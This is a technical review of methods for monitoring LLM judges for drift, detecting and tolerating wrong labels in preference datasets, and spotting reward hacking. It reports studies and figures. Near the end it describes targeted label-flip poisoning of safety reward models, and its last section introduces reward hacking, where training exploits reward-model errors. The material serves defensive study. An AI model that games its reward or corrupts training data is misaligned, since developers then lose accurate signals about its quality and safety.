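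Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations after adjusting for who was scoring. B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded). Over the whole period, the raw scores show almost no trend, while the adjusted scores rise by about 0.10 a month. A's scores alone rise by 0.12 a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment.

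B's strictness relative to A varied by criterion, so a single correction for B would not have been enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on the agent's response delays but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. However, B flagged critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with A's 5.0%, so B was more lenient on the most serious faults. Developers should therefore estimate a reviewer's strictness separately for each criterion.

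The adjustment works because A and B overlap, but it has the same weakness as double scoring. If both had become more lenient over the summer, the adjusted scores would have risen in the same way. Zhang and Esposito assume this did not happen. They offer some outside support, since complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues. Having A score some of the March recordings again in August would have been a more direct test.

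A developer also can't use release records to tell whether the rater or the model changed, because most of the movement in the agent's overall score happened between batches with no recorded software release. The supplier of the underlying model may have updated it under the same name, someone may have changed a setting without logging it, or the mix of candidates may have shifted.

### Betting that the judge has changed

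*Who Drifted* turns repeated scoring into a continuous test for language-model judges. In its main configuration, the test works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set of 200 items with human labels, which stay frozen.
2. After every fifth live item, the current judge scores one anchor, picked at random.
3. The team converts the difference between the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, into a gap g = (y − h + 1)/2. A gap of 0.5 means that judge and human agree, and a lower gap means that the judge is stricter.
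4. The baseline q is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always a little harsh therefore raises no alarm by staying that way.
5. The team bets that the judge has become stricter. The evidence starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g), where the size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. A second bet, with the sign reversed, looks for leniency.
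6. The alarm sounds when the evidence from any bet reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria the judge scores and α is the acceptable false alarm rate.

If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average q and the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. Five criteria and two directions make ten bets, so a threshold of 100 on each keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 10% or less. This limit covers the whole life of the monitor, so the team can look at the evidence after every anchor and stop whenever it likes. A test designed for a single batch of gold items doesn't guarantee its false-alarm rate when the team checks repeatedly.

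Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a new version of the judge scores everything a fifth of the scale lower, reducing the gap to 0.4. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.1.

| Anchors scored since the change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 10.8 |
| 48 | 97.0 |
| 49 | 106.7 |

The alarm sounds at the 49th anchor, 245 live items after the change. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the evidence sometimes falls. As with gold items, halving the size of a small shift means it takes about four times as many anchors to detect.

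### Naming the culprit

A second monitor checks the live work. A cheap judge scores every item, and the strong judge scores a sample, which is used to correct the cheap judge's scores through prediction-powered inference. The monitor runs a separate betting test for a fall in quality on each combination of topic and criterion. Six topics and five criteria make 30 tests, so each needs a threshold of 300 to keep the same 10% false alarm rate overall.

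The verdict depends on both alarms and on a guard window W, the number of items the team waits for an alarm on the anchors after an alarm on the live work.

| Alarm on live work | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change found |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Yes, before it or within W items after it | The judge changed |
| Yes | No, or more than W items later | The model changed |

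A decline in the model can't affect the anchors, because they are old items that the model no longer changes. The team would blame the judge for such a decline only if the anchor monitor gave a false alarm, which has a probability of at most 10%. But a change in the judge affects both monitors, because the same judge scores the anchors and the live work. When the judge becomes stricter, the live scores fall and may set off the live monitor. If that happens more than W items before the anchor monitor sounds, the team wrongly blames the model. The anchor monitor therefore has to sound before the live monitor, or at most W items after it.

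Even if the team finds that the judge has drifted, the model may have changed too, and the live monitor can't show whether it has until the team sets a new baseline for the judge.

### Results on two datasets

*Who Drifted* tests the method on 1,498 assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, two datasets with human ratings. Each condition has 60 runs. Each run has 1,200 live items, with a change after the first 300.

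In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice to the monitor. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically after about 555. The other ten TL;DR runs raised no alarm. The monitor never attributed the change to the model, but this was partly guaranteed, because the live monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge mostly raised them.

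A stricter judge is a harder test because it also sets off the live monitor. The researcher prompted the original judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table shows how many of 120 runs ended in a wrong verdict that blamed the model alone. In half of the runs the model had also got worse, but the correct verdict under the rule was still to blame the judge.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
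|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The strict prompt lowered scores more on the summaries than on HelpSteer2, so the anchors revealed the drift sooner, after about 205 items rather than 370. The only drawback of a longer window is that the team must wait longer before it can attribute a change to the model.

The method fails badly with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 live items, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When the judge became harsher by a quarter of the scale, the live monitor raised an alarm roughly 300 items before the anchors did, so the team would have blamed the model in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors, one scored after every five live items, those counts fell to 0 and 5.

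A better live monitor makes this problem worse. On HelpSteer2, with the 200 anchors, the strict prompt and a guard window of 50, raising the strong judge's sample from 10% to 30% of live items increased the share of wrong verdicts from 7% to 33%. The larger sample let the live monitor detect the judge's stricter scores sooner, but the anchors detected them no faster than before. A team that monitors its model more closely therefore also needs more anchors.

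The usual alternative is a rolling test, which compares the most recent gaps with the baseline at a 5% false alarm rate. It repeats the comparison after every new anchor, so false alarms build up. On streams without drift, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% on both for the betting method. A classical test with a threshold set on separate streams without drift reduced false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the version change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

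The full setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live item, and the anchors account for 20 of those 64 points. It is better at detecting a changed judge than at detecting a worse model. When only the model got worse, it was correct in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, and in most of the other runs it missed the decline.

### What changes when a judge changes version

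Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the methods of exam boards to 12 language models, which each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. The models' average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 0 to 1,000 scale. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Yet all 12 models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks on the Brazilian essays (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed how harsh it was.

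Five of the comparisons paired an older model with a newer one from the same company. The last column gives a 90% interval for the change in agreement with human marks. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Version change | Shift in average mark | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
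| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that the marks would shift while agreement with humans stayed the same. The prediction was wrong. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases, so a team that tracked it would have had some warning. (The version change in *Who Drifted* was silent in a different sense, because nobody announced it.)

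Marking the same essays with the old and new versions of the judge is a better check than tracking agreement. With 20 essays, this comparison detects four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100 essays. Tracking agreement on 20 essays detects the 133-point shift 77% of the time and doesn't show its direction or size. A team should save the old version's marks for this comparison, because the provider can cut off access to that version, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during the study.

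Comparing averages can still miss important changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score several hundred research proposals, and the scoring changed in a different way for each model.

- Qwen 3.6 was more generous than Qwen 3.5 to weak and strong proposals alike, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. A correction based on anchors can repair most of a shift like this in the average.
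- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more generous to strong ones, by 0.43. The average moved by only 0.11, which could be chance. Many proposals changed places, so the team has to score the old ones again or keep the old judge.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific critique of each. A team shouldn't use it for this task.

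The anchor test in *Who Drifted* bets on the average gap, so it could easily miss a change like Gemma's. One remedy is to bet separately on weak and strong anchors. Using two bets raises the threshold from 100 to 200, which takes only seven more anchors in the worked example. The larger delay arises because each bet uses only half the anchors, so the alarm would take about 112 anchors in total instead of 49. A judge that changes on only one topic, such as computer code, poses the same problem, because the test pools anchors from all topics.

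For a planned change of judge, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls. It checks first whether most scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does when the same version scores twice, and finally whether the average has shifted. The size of a shift on the anchors is only a rough guide to its size on other proposals. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the other proposals. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool.

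An alarm on the anchors also doesn't mean that the new judge is worse. In Guo's main sample, Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 82% of papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%, while human reviewers gave them in 31% of their reviews. The newer version is too strict by that standard, but closer to the humans than the older one. Its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older version. Another model checked both versions' critiques against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's. Much of the added severity therefore came from finding more real faults. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted still left their accept shares 79 points apart.

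### When the standard changes

The verdict depends on the anchor labels still matching what the developers want. Suppose a company decides that medical answers should be shorter and rewrites the judge's instructions. The judge now gives lower scores to the long answers in the anchor set, but their frozen labels are still favorable, so the alarm reports a fault in the judge when it is following the new policy. If the company forgets to rewrite the instructions, the judge keeps scoring the anchors as before, and the alarm stays off even though the judge is applying the wrong standard.

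*Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and setting a new baseline. The people who write the new labels may have drifted too, as the Finnish examiners did. A team can check by having them also relabel some old items that the policy change doesn't affect. If those labels have changed too, the raters have drifted. Labels that were wrong from the start matter less here, because the baseline already includes any constant gap between the judge and the labels.

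Anchors should also stay unpublished, because a new judge may have seen public items and their labels in training. Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to all 11 of the already decided papers it said it recognised, when Guo would have expected about five. A judge that remembers the anchors can score them differently from new work of the same quality, which may trigger a false alarm or hide drift in the live scores.

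## Finding wrong labels in preference data

Even a reliable rater mislabels some preference pairs, and a developer who trains on individual labels needs to know which ones. Many public datasets don't record who gave each label, so the developer can't start by looking for bad raters. They have to find the wrong labels using the pairs themselves and another opinion about which response is better.

### Why accuracy hides wrong labels

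Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether this check reveals wrong labels. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and left the test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion. The table shows how much the smaller model's accuracy fell and how closely scores followed response length.

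| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Few developers would investigate a drop of 0.9 points. But the margin (the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's) shrank much faster. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, and swapping 32.6% halved the larger model's.

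The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. If honest raters prefer A with probability p, and a share ρ of labels is swapped at random, then

P(label favours A) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ρ) × (p − 1/2)

Suppose p is 90%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. If 20% of the labels are swapped, 74% of all labels still favour A, but the margin that fits them falls to 1.05. Random swaps shrink the margin without reversing it as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, so it still counts the pair as correct.

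As the labels became less informative, the scores followed length more closely. When 50% of the labels are wrong, they contain no information, and the ordinary correlation between score and length falls because the scores shrink toward zero. The ranking of responses still follows their length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu's summary compares this figure with the 0.16 for clean labels, but 0.16 is an ordinary correlation, and the rise on that measure is to 0.29.

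Wrong labels also harm whatever uses the reward model's scores. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reference model trained on unswapped labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as more labels were wrong and vanished at 50%. Yet every model trained on wrong labels gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, as must happen when a model picks its highest-scoring response from a larger set.

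Better tests exist, but they need a clean model as a reference, which a developer with only one dataset doesn't have. When Wu compared a corrupted model's answers with a clean model's on the same pairs, a standard test detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labeled by a language model. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

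### Why most flagged labels may be right

The simplest detector compares each label with a reference and flags the disagreements. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the reference is right 80% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 labels with this reference and with a more accurate one.

| | Reference right 80% of the time | Reference right 95% of the time |
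|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Correct labels flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | 31% | 68% |
| Wrong labels left after removing all flagged pairs | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| Wrong labels left after flipping all flagged labels | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

With the weaker reference, more than two-thirds of the flagged labels are correct, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the reference therefore has many more chances to flag a correct label by mistake. Flipping all the flagged labels makes every label match the reference, so the dataset becomes exactly as accurate as the reference, with twice as many wrong labels as before. Removing the flagged labels discards 180 correct ones but leaves a more accurate dataset.

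The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong depends heavily on how many labels in the dataset are wrong. The automatic checker that Pan and colleagues used flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. If those were the true error rates, a reference that is right 95% of the time would flag labels correctly about 92% of the time in HH-RLHF but only about 22% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

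A developer who can pay for some expert review can use the flags to choose which pairs the experts check. With the weaker reference, experts would find one wrong label for every 3.25 flagged pairs they read, compared with one for every ten pairs read at random. At the lawyers' rate of $16 a judgement, each wrong label found would cost $52 instead of $160.

These figures all assume that the reference's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. In practice, both cluster on pairs of responses that are close in quality, so the reference will miss more wrong labels than the table shows.

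### Margins, votes and judges

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data, most of which use one of three detectors. The *reward gap* needs only the dataset itself. A developer trains several reward models on it (eight in this version, from different random starts) and averages their margins on each pair:

gap = average of [ r(preferred response) − r(rejected response) ]

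The developer then flags a fixed share of pairs with the smallest gaps, which are usually negative. An isolated mistake stands out because similar pairs contradict it. But these models learned from the same labels they are checking. If many raters share a mistake, the models learn it too, and the gap looks normal. The developer also has to guess how many labels to flag. If 6% of labels are wrong and the developer flags 20%, at least 70% of the flagged labels are correct.

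A *vote of reward models* checks labels against the scores of several outside models. Yeh and Li used six high-scoring public reward models and flagged a pair when at least four scored the rejected response higher. A stricter version requires all six. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority rule would catch 90% of wrong labels, and 86% of the labels it flagged would be wrong. The unanimous rule would hardly ever flag a correct label but would catch only 26% of the wrong ones. Real reward models share training data and biases, so their errors are not independent. If all six always agreed, the vote would be no better than a single model, and only 31% of flagged labels would be wrong.

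A *language-model judge* reads the prompt and scores both responses, and the developer flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o as the judge and randomised the order of the responses, because judges often favour the response in a particular position. They read 100 pairs on which the judge disagreed with a majority vote of reward models, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. When both responses were harmful, the judge still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs. The reward models tended to disagree with each other on these pairs, which made the vote more likely to remove them.

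The judge should not see the existing label. Wu tested 15 language models by falsely telling them they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

Sending a suspect label back to the person who gave it may not help much either. Wu had 50 people choose between responses and then explain their choice, but on four of the 20 pairs the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. The page showed only one response, so a side-by-side review would probably catch more.

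### Estimating the chance that a label is flipped

A margin becomes more useful when a developer combines it with how often labels are wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this during training. Their method is an extension of the Dawid–Skene approach in which the model being trained supplies the opinion about the true label. It takes the preference pairs, the identity of each rater if known, and the model's current probability p that the recorded preference is the true one. If η is the rater's estimated reliability, the chance that the label is right is

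w = p × η / [ p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η) ]

The rater's new η is the average of w over their labels. Training then counts the recorded preference with weight w and the opposite preference with weight 1 − w.

The method works with several training algorithms, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. In DPO, the push from a label, meaning the amount by which it increases the margin, is proportional to 1 − p. With the weights from RE-PO, it is proportional to w − p. The table uses a reliability of 90%.

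| The label and the model's scores | p | Chance the label is right (w) | Push in DPO | Push with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, by 2 points | 88% | 99% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Scores are equal | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Contradict, by 1 point | 27% | 77% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Contradict, by 2 points | 12% | 55% | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Contradict, by 3 points | 5% | 31% | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Contradict, by 5 points | 0.7% | 6% | 0.99 | 0.05 |

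In DPO, the labels that contradict the model most have the greatest influence, and they are also the most likely to be wrong. RE-PO removes most of that influence. For a rater with a reliability above 50%, w is always larger than p, so the influence shrinks toward zero without changing sign. Cao and colleagues describe RE-PO as reversing the direction of training on wrong labels, but its formula doesn't do that for such raters.

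The method fails if the model starts out badly wrong, because correct labels then look like errors. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and start from models that already follow instructions well. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chatbot responses, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result used an initial reliability of 90%, the best of four starting values on that benchmark. The other three gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, so a developer who can't tune the setting should expect a gain closer to three points than seven.

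Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility that neither response is better. They calculate the margin as DPO does, from how much training has raised the probability of each response relative to the starting model. They convert it to a standard score, z, by subtracting the recent average margin and dividing by the recent spread. Each pair then gets three scores:

- label correct: log a₁ + z/τ₁
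- label flipped: log a₂ − z/τ₁
- tie: log a₃ − |z|/τ₂

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how sharply the scores respond to z. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum gives three weights that add up to one. If all the constants are 1, a pair with z = 2 gets a weight of 96% on "correct", one with z = −2 gets 96% on "flipped", and one with z = 0 gets a third on each. The method combines normal training, reversed training and training toward a zero margin in proportion to these weights, and it differs little from ordinary DPO when no weight is dominant.

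Cho and colleagues point out that these weights are not probabilities. When they swapped 5% of the labels, "flipped" received 26.5% of the total weight. With 20% swapped, a swapped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an unswapped one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That can be accurate enough for adjusting training, but not for concluding that a particular label is wrong. Subtracting the average margin can make a correct label look flipped. If the average margin is 1 and the spread is 1, a pair with a margin of +0.5 gets z = −0.5 and looks more like a flip than a correct label, even though a positive margin means the model's ranking matches the label. The method can also fail when the model and its starting version share an error.

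Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, no better than plain DPO. Cho and colleagues used one fixed recipe throughout, so RE-PO's result is consistent with its sensitivity to settings, but they also developed a competing method.

### What one label can reveal

Some wrong labels are undetectable however good the scores are. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that a detector knows the true scores exactly, that it has one label per pair and that half the labels are flipped. The smallest possible error rate in deciding whether a label is flipped is then

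1 / (1 + e^d)

where d is the size of the true lead. This is 50% when the responses are equally good, 27% for a lead of one point and 5% for a lead of three. An honest choice of the lower-scoring response looks exactly like a flip. The earlier table shows the same limit when only 10% of labels are flipped. A label that contradicts a two-point lead is still slightly more likely to be an honest choice than a flipped one.

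Finding every flip is harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible if every pair has a lead somewhat greater than log n, where n is the number of pairs. For HH-RLHF, that would be about 12 points. With a lead that large, honest raters would choose the lower-scoring response about six times in a million. No method can find every flip from one label per pair if a fixed share of pairs have leads below some limit, as in any real dataset.

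### Which cleaning methods helped

Yeh and Li had no true labels to compare with, so they judged each cleaning method by the model trained on its output. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each with DPO, and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for the three detectors and for one method that keeps 6,000 complex prompts without checking any labels.

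| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
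| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs flagged by a majority vote gave the highest average score on all four datasets. It also beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm and, with other base models, in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset and model. But across all 13 cleaning methods and four datasets, only 22 of the 52 results were better than leaving the data alone.

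The majority vote's win calls for caution because a committee of reward models chose the data and another reward model graded the result, so a preference that reward models share would look like an improvement. When GPT-4o compared the responses instead, the majority vote came first only on HelpSteer2, and keeping complex prompts came first on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The majority vote also flags every pair that the unanimous vote flags, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF removing the smaller, unanimously flagged set nearly halved the score, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Label quality alone can hardly explain this difference, and with only one figure for each combination, we can't tell how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

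The prompt filter's success suggests that some of the benefit of cleaning is unrelated to labels. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests to describe products without any product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so neither deserved to be preferred.

This also helps explain why removing pairs scored higher than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Flipping can't repair a bad prompt or a pair of harmful responses, and it turns every false alarm into a new wrong label (see the base-rate table). Selective flipping can still work. When Cho and colleagues removed PLC-DPO's option to train on reversed labels, its average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. PLC-DPO reverses a label only as far as its weights support it,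 whereas flipping in the 20 comparisons applied to every pair that crossed a threshold.

The amount of data to remove depends on the dataset. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30%, which is close to the known error rate in HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, where Pan and colleagues' checker flagged only 6% of labels, the reward-gap method did worse than no cleaning at every removal level. Its score fell steadily from 3.99 with 10% of the data removed to 3.73 with 40%.

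### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Developers can also leave the data alone and change how the model learns from it. An early example for language models is R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It gives each pair i its own correction, δᵢ:

P(recorded preference) = σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) + δᵢ )

A large δᵢ lets the model account for a strange label without changing the scores. To stop the model from explaining away every label, training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of correction. The best correction at each step is

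δᵢ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ], 0 )

With λ = 0.5, the first term is zero. A label that agrees with the scores gets no correction, and a label that contradicts them by three points gets a correction of 3, which cancels the contradiction. The correction reduces that label's push on the scores from 0.95 to 0.5. In general, a label's push is at most λ. R3M therefore limits the damage from a wrong label, but the label still pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

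R3M outperformed standard training in three simulated robot tasks, both when the label errors were random and when simulated raters gave too much weight to the last moments of each attempt. It also outperformed DPO in dialogue and summarisation. Its guarantee holds only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't apply when a fixed share of labels, such as one in ten, is wrong.

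Luo and colleagues designed their method, RW-DPO, for a constant share of wrong labels. Each pair has a weight between 1 and 0, where 1 means trusting the label, 0.5 means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. The method works in rounds:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, giving every pair a weight of 1.
2. Divide each margin by the typical spread of margins, without subtracting the average, so that a negative number still means that the model contradicts the label.
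3. Keep the weight at 1 for labels that the model agrees with or only mildly contradicts, and lower it for the rest.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

Lowering a label's weight carries a penalty, but the penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so the weight can reach zero if the model keeps strongly contradicting the label. The guarantee assumes that the first round already points in roughly the right direction, because the mirror-image problem applies here too. When Luo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate did not fall as more labels were flipped. It even exceeded the win rate of DPO trained on the original labels, perhaps because those contained errors too.

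Other methods use the content of each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses features of the pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped, which helps if errors depend on those features. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the model's predictions for similar responses, then train without a set share of labels that fit badly. The best share to keep was about one minus the error rate, so the developer needs an estimate of that rate. The method also assumes that correct labels fit the predictions for similar responses better than wrong ones do.

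### Hard pairs that look mislabelled

Every detector described here treats labels that contradict the scores as suspect, but honest raters produce many such labels on close pairs. If A scores half a point higher than B, 38% of honest choices will still go to B. These choices are useful because they show that the gap is small. If a filter removes them, the remaining labels all favour A, and nothing in the data limits how large a gap the model learns.

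But wrong labels also do the most harm in close pairs. Wu swapped 30% of labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact and changed the smaller model's ranking of 23% of test pairs, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40% of rankings, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Luo and colleagues' result implies that these more harmful errors are also the hardest to detect, because a single label can't reveal them.

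Light filtering seems to be less risky than heavy filtering. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed suspect pairs from a set of about 102,000 used to train reward models on safety. Removing 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, but removing 10% raised it only to 93.4. They suggest that the larger cut discarded rare borderline cases that the model needed.

A developer can instead collect more labels for close pairs and record how the votes split. When one response leads by half a point, a majority of five independent raters picks the better response only 72% of the time, but the model can learn from a three-to-two vote that the pair is close. PLC-DPO is designed to get a similar effect from one label per pair by treating some pairs as ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs of equal quality, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of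 comparisons with DPO, while RE-PO, which has no tie option, won 51.6%. PLC-DPO responds only weakly to real disagreement between raters. On a dataset with several human labels per pair, its average weight on "tie" was 8.1% when the raters were unanimous and 10.0% when most of them called a tie.

### Deliberate corruption

Random errors are spread over the whole dataset, but an adversary can concentrate errors in part of it. Most of the earlier fixed-dataset methods reviewed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) are designed for random noise. Pan and colleagues warn that their method may fail if an adversary's labels imitate the patterns of correct ones.

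Reversing a small share of labels can noticeably weaken a reward model. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, reversing 0.5% of labels, chosen for their relevance to safety, lowered the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary chat fell only from 89.4 to 89.1. When 5% of labels, chosen the same way, were reversed, the safety score fell to 71.8 and the chat score rose slightly. Reversing 5% at random left the safety score almost unchanged, so a developer who has tested a system only against random errors knows little about its resistance to targeted ones.

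In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about machine learning in general. They argue that targeted corruption doesn't show up in statistics for the whole dataset, and that average results hide the worst cases. They advise defenders to identify the most vulnerable cases and protect those first.

Calculating disagreement with the reference separately for each topic and each source of labels can reveal wrong labels that barely change the overall rate. Suppose 500 labels in a dataset of 100,000 are reversed, all of them in one topic with 2,000 pairs. A random sample of 200 pairs from the whole dataset has a 37% chance of containing none of the reversed labels. A reference that is right 80% of the time disagrees with 20% of correct labels, and the reversed ones raise the overall rate only to 20.3%. Within the topic,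 a quarter of the labels are wrong and the rate is 35%. A sample of 200 pairs from that topic would show the difference clearly, since chance alone moves the rate by only about three percentage points.

Developers have to split the data by a property that the wrong labels share. If 500 wrong labels were spread over 50 topics but came from one supplier that provided 2,000 pairs, no topic would look unusual, but the supplier would. Developers therefore need to record where each label came from when they collect it, because they can't reconstruct that information from the pairs afterwards.

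## Detecting reward hacking by the gap between training reward and reference reward

The errors of a judge or reward model can become more common during training, unlike wrong labels in a fixed dataset, because training makes high-scoring responses more frequent whether or not they deserve their scores. Developers therefore have to compare the training reward with the reference reward repeatedly throughout training and watch whether the gap grows.

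Some growth in the gap is harmless. Suppose the training reward is the true reward plus random error, and the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true reward. When the training reward rises by ten points, the true reward rises by only about eight, because training favours some responses whose scores were raised by random error. The gap has grown by about two points even though the model has improved. A judge that overrates every response by the same amount is also harmless, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because it still ranks the responses correctly.

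Errors in the training reward do damage when they depend on something the model can produce more of. If longer answers were usually better in the data that a reward model learned from, it will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A growing gap between the training reward and the reference reward therefore shows that some of the apparent gain is false. To tell whether the model is getting worse, the developer also has to look at the reference reward itself.

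### How the gap grows with optimisation

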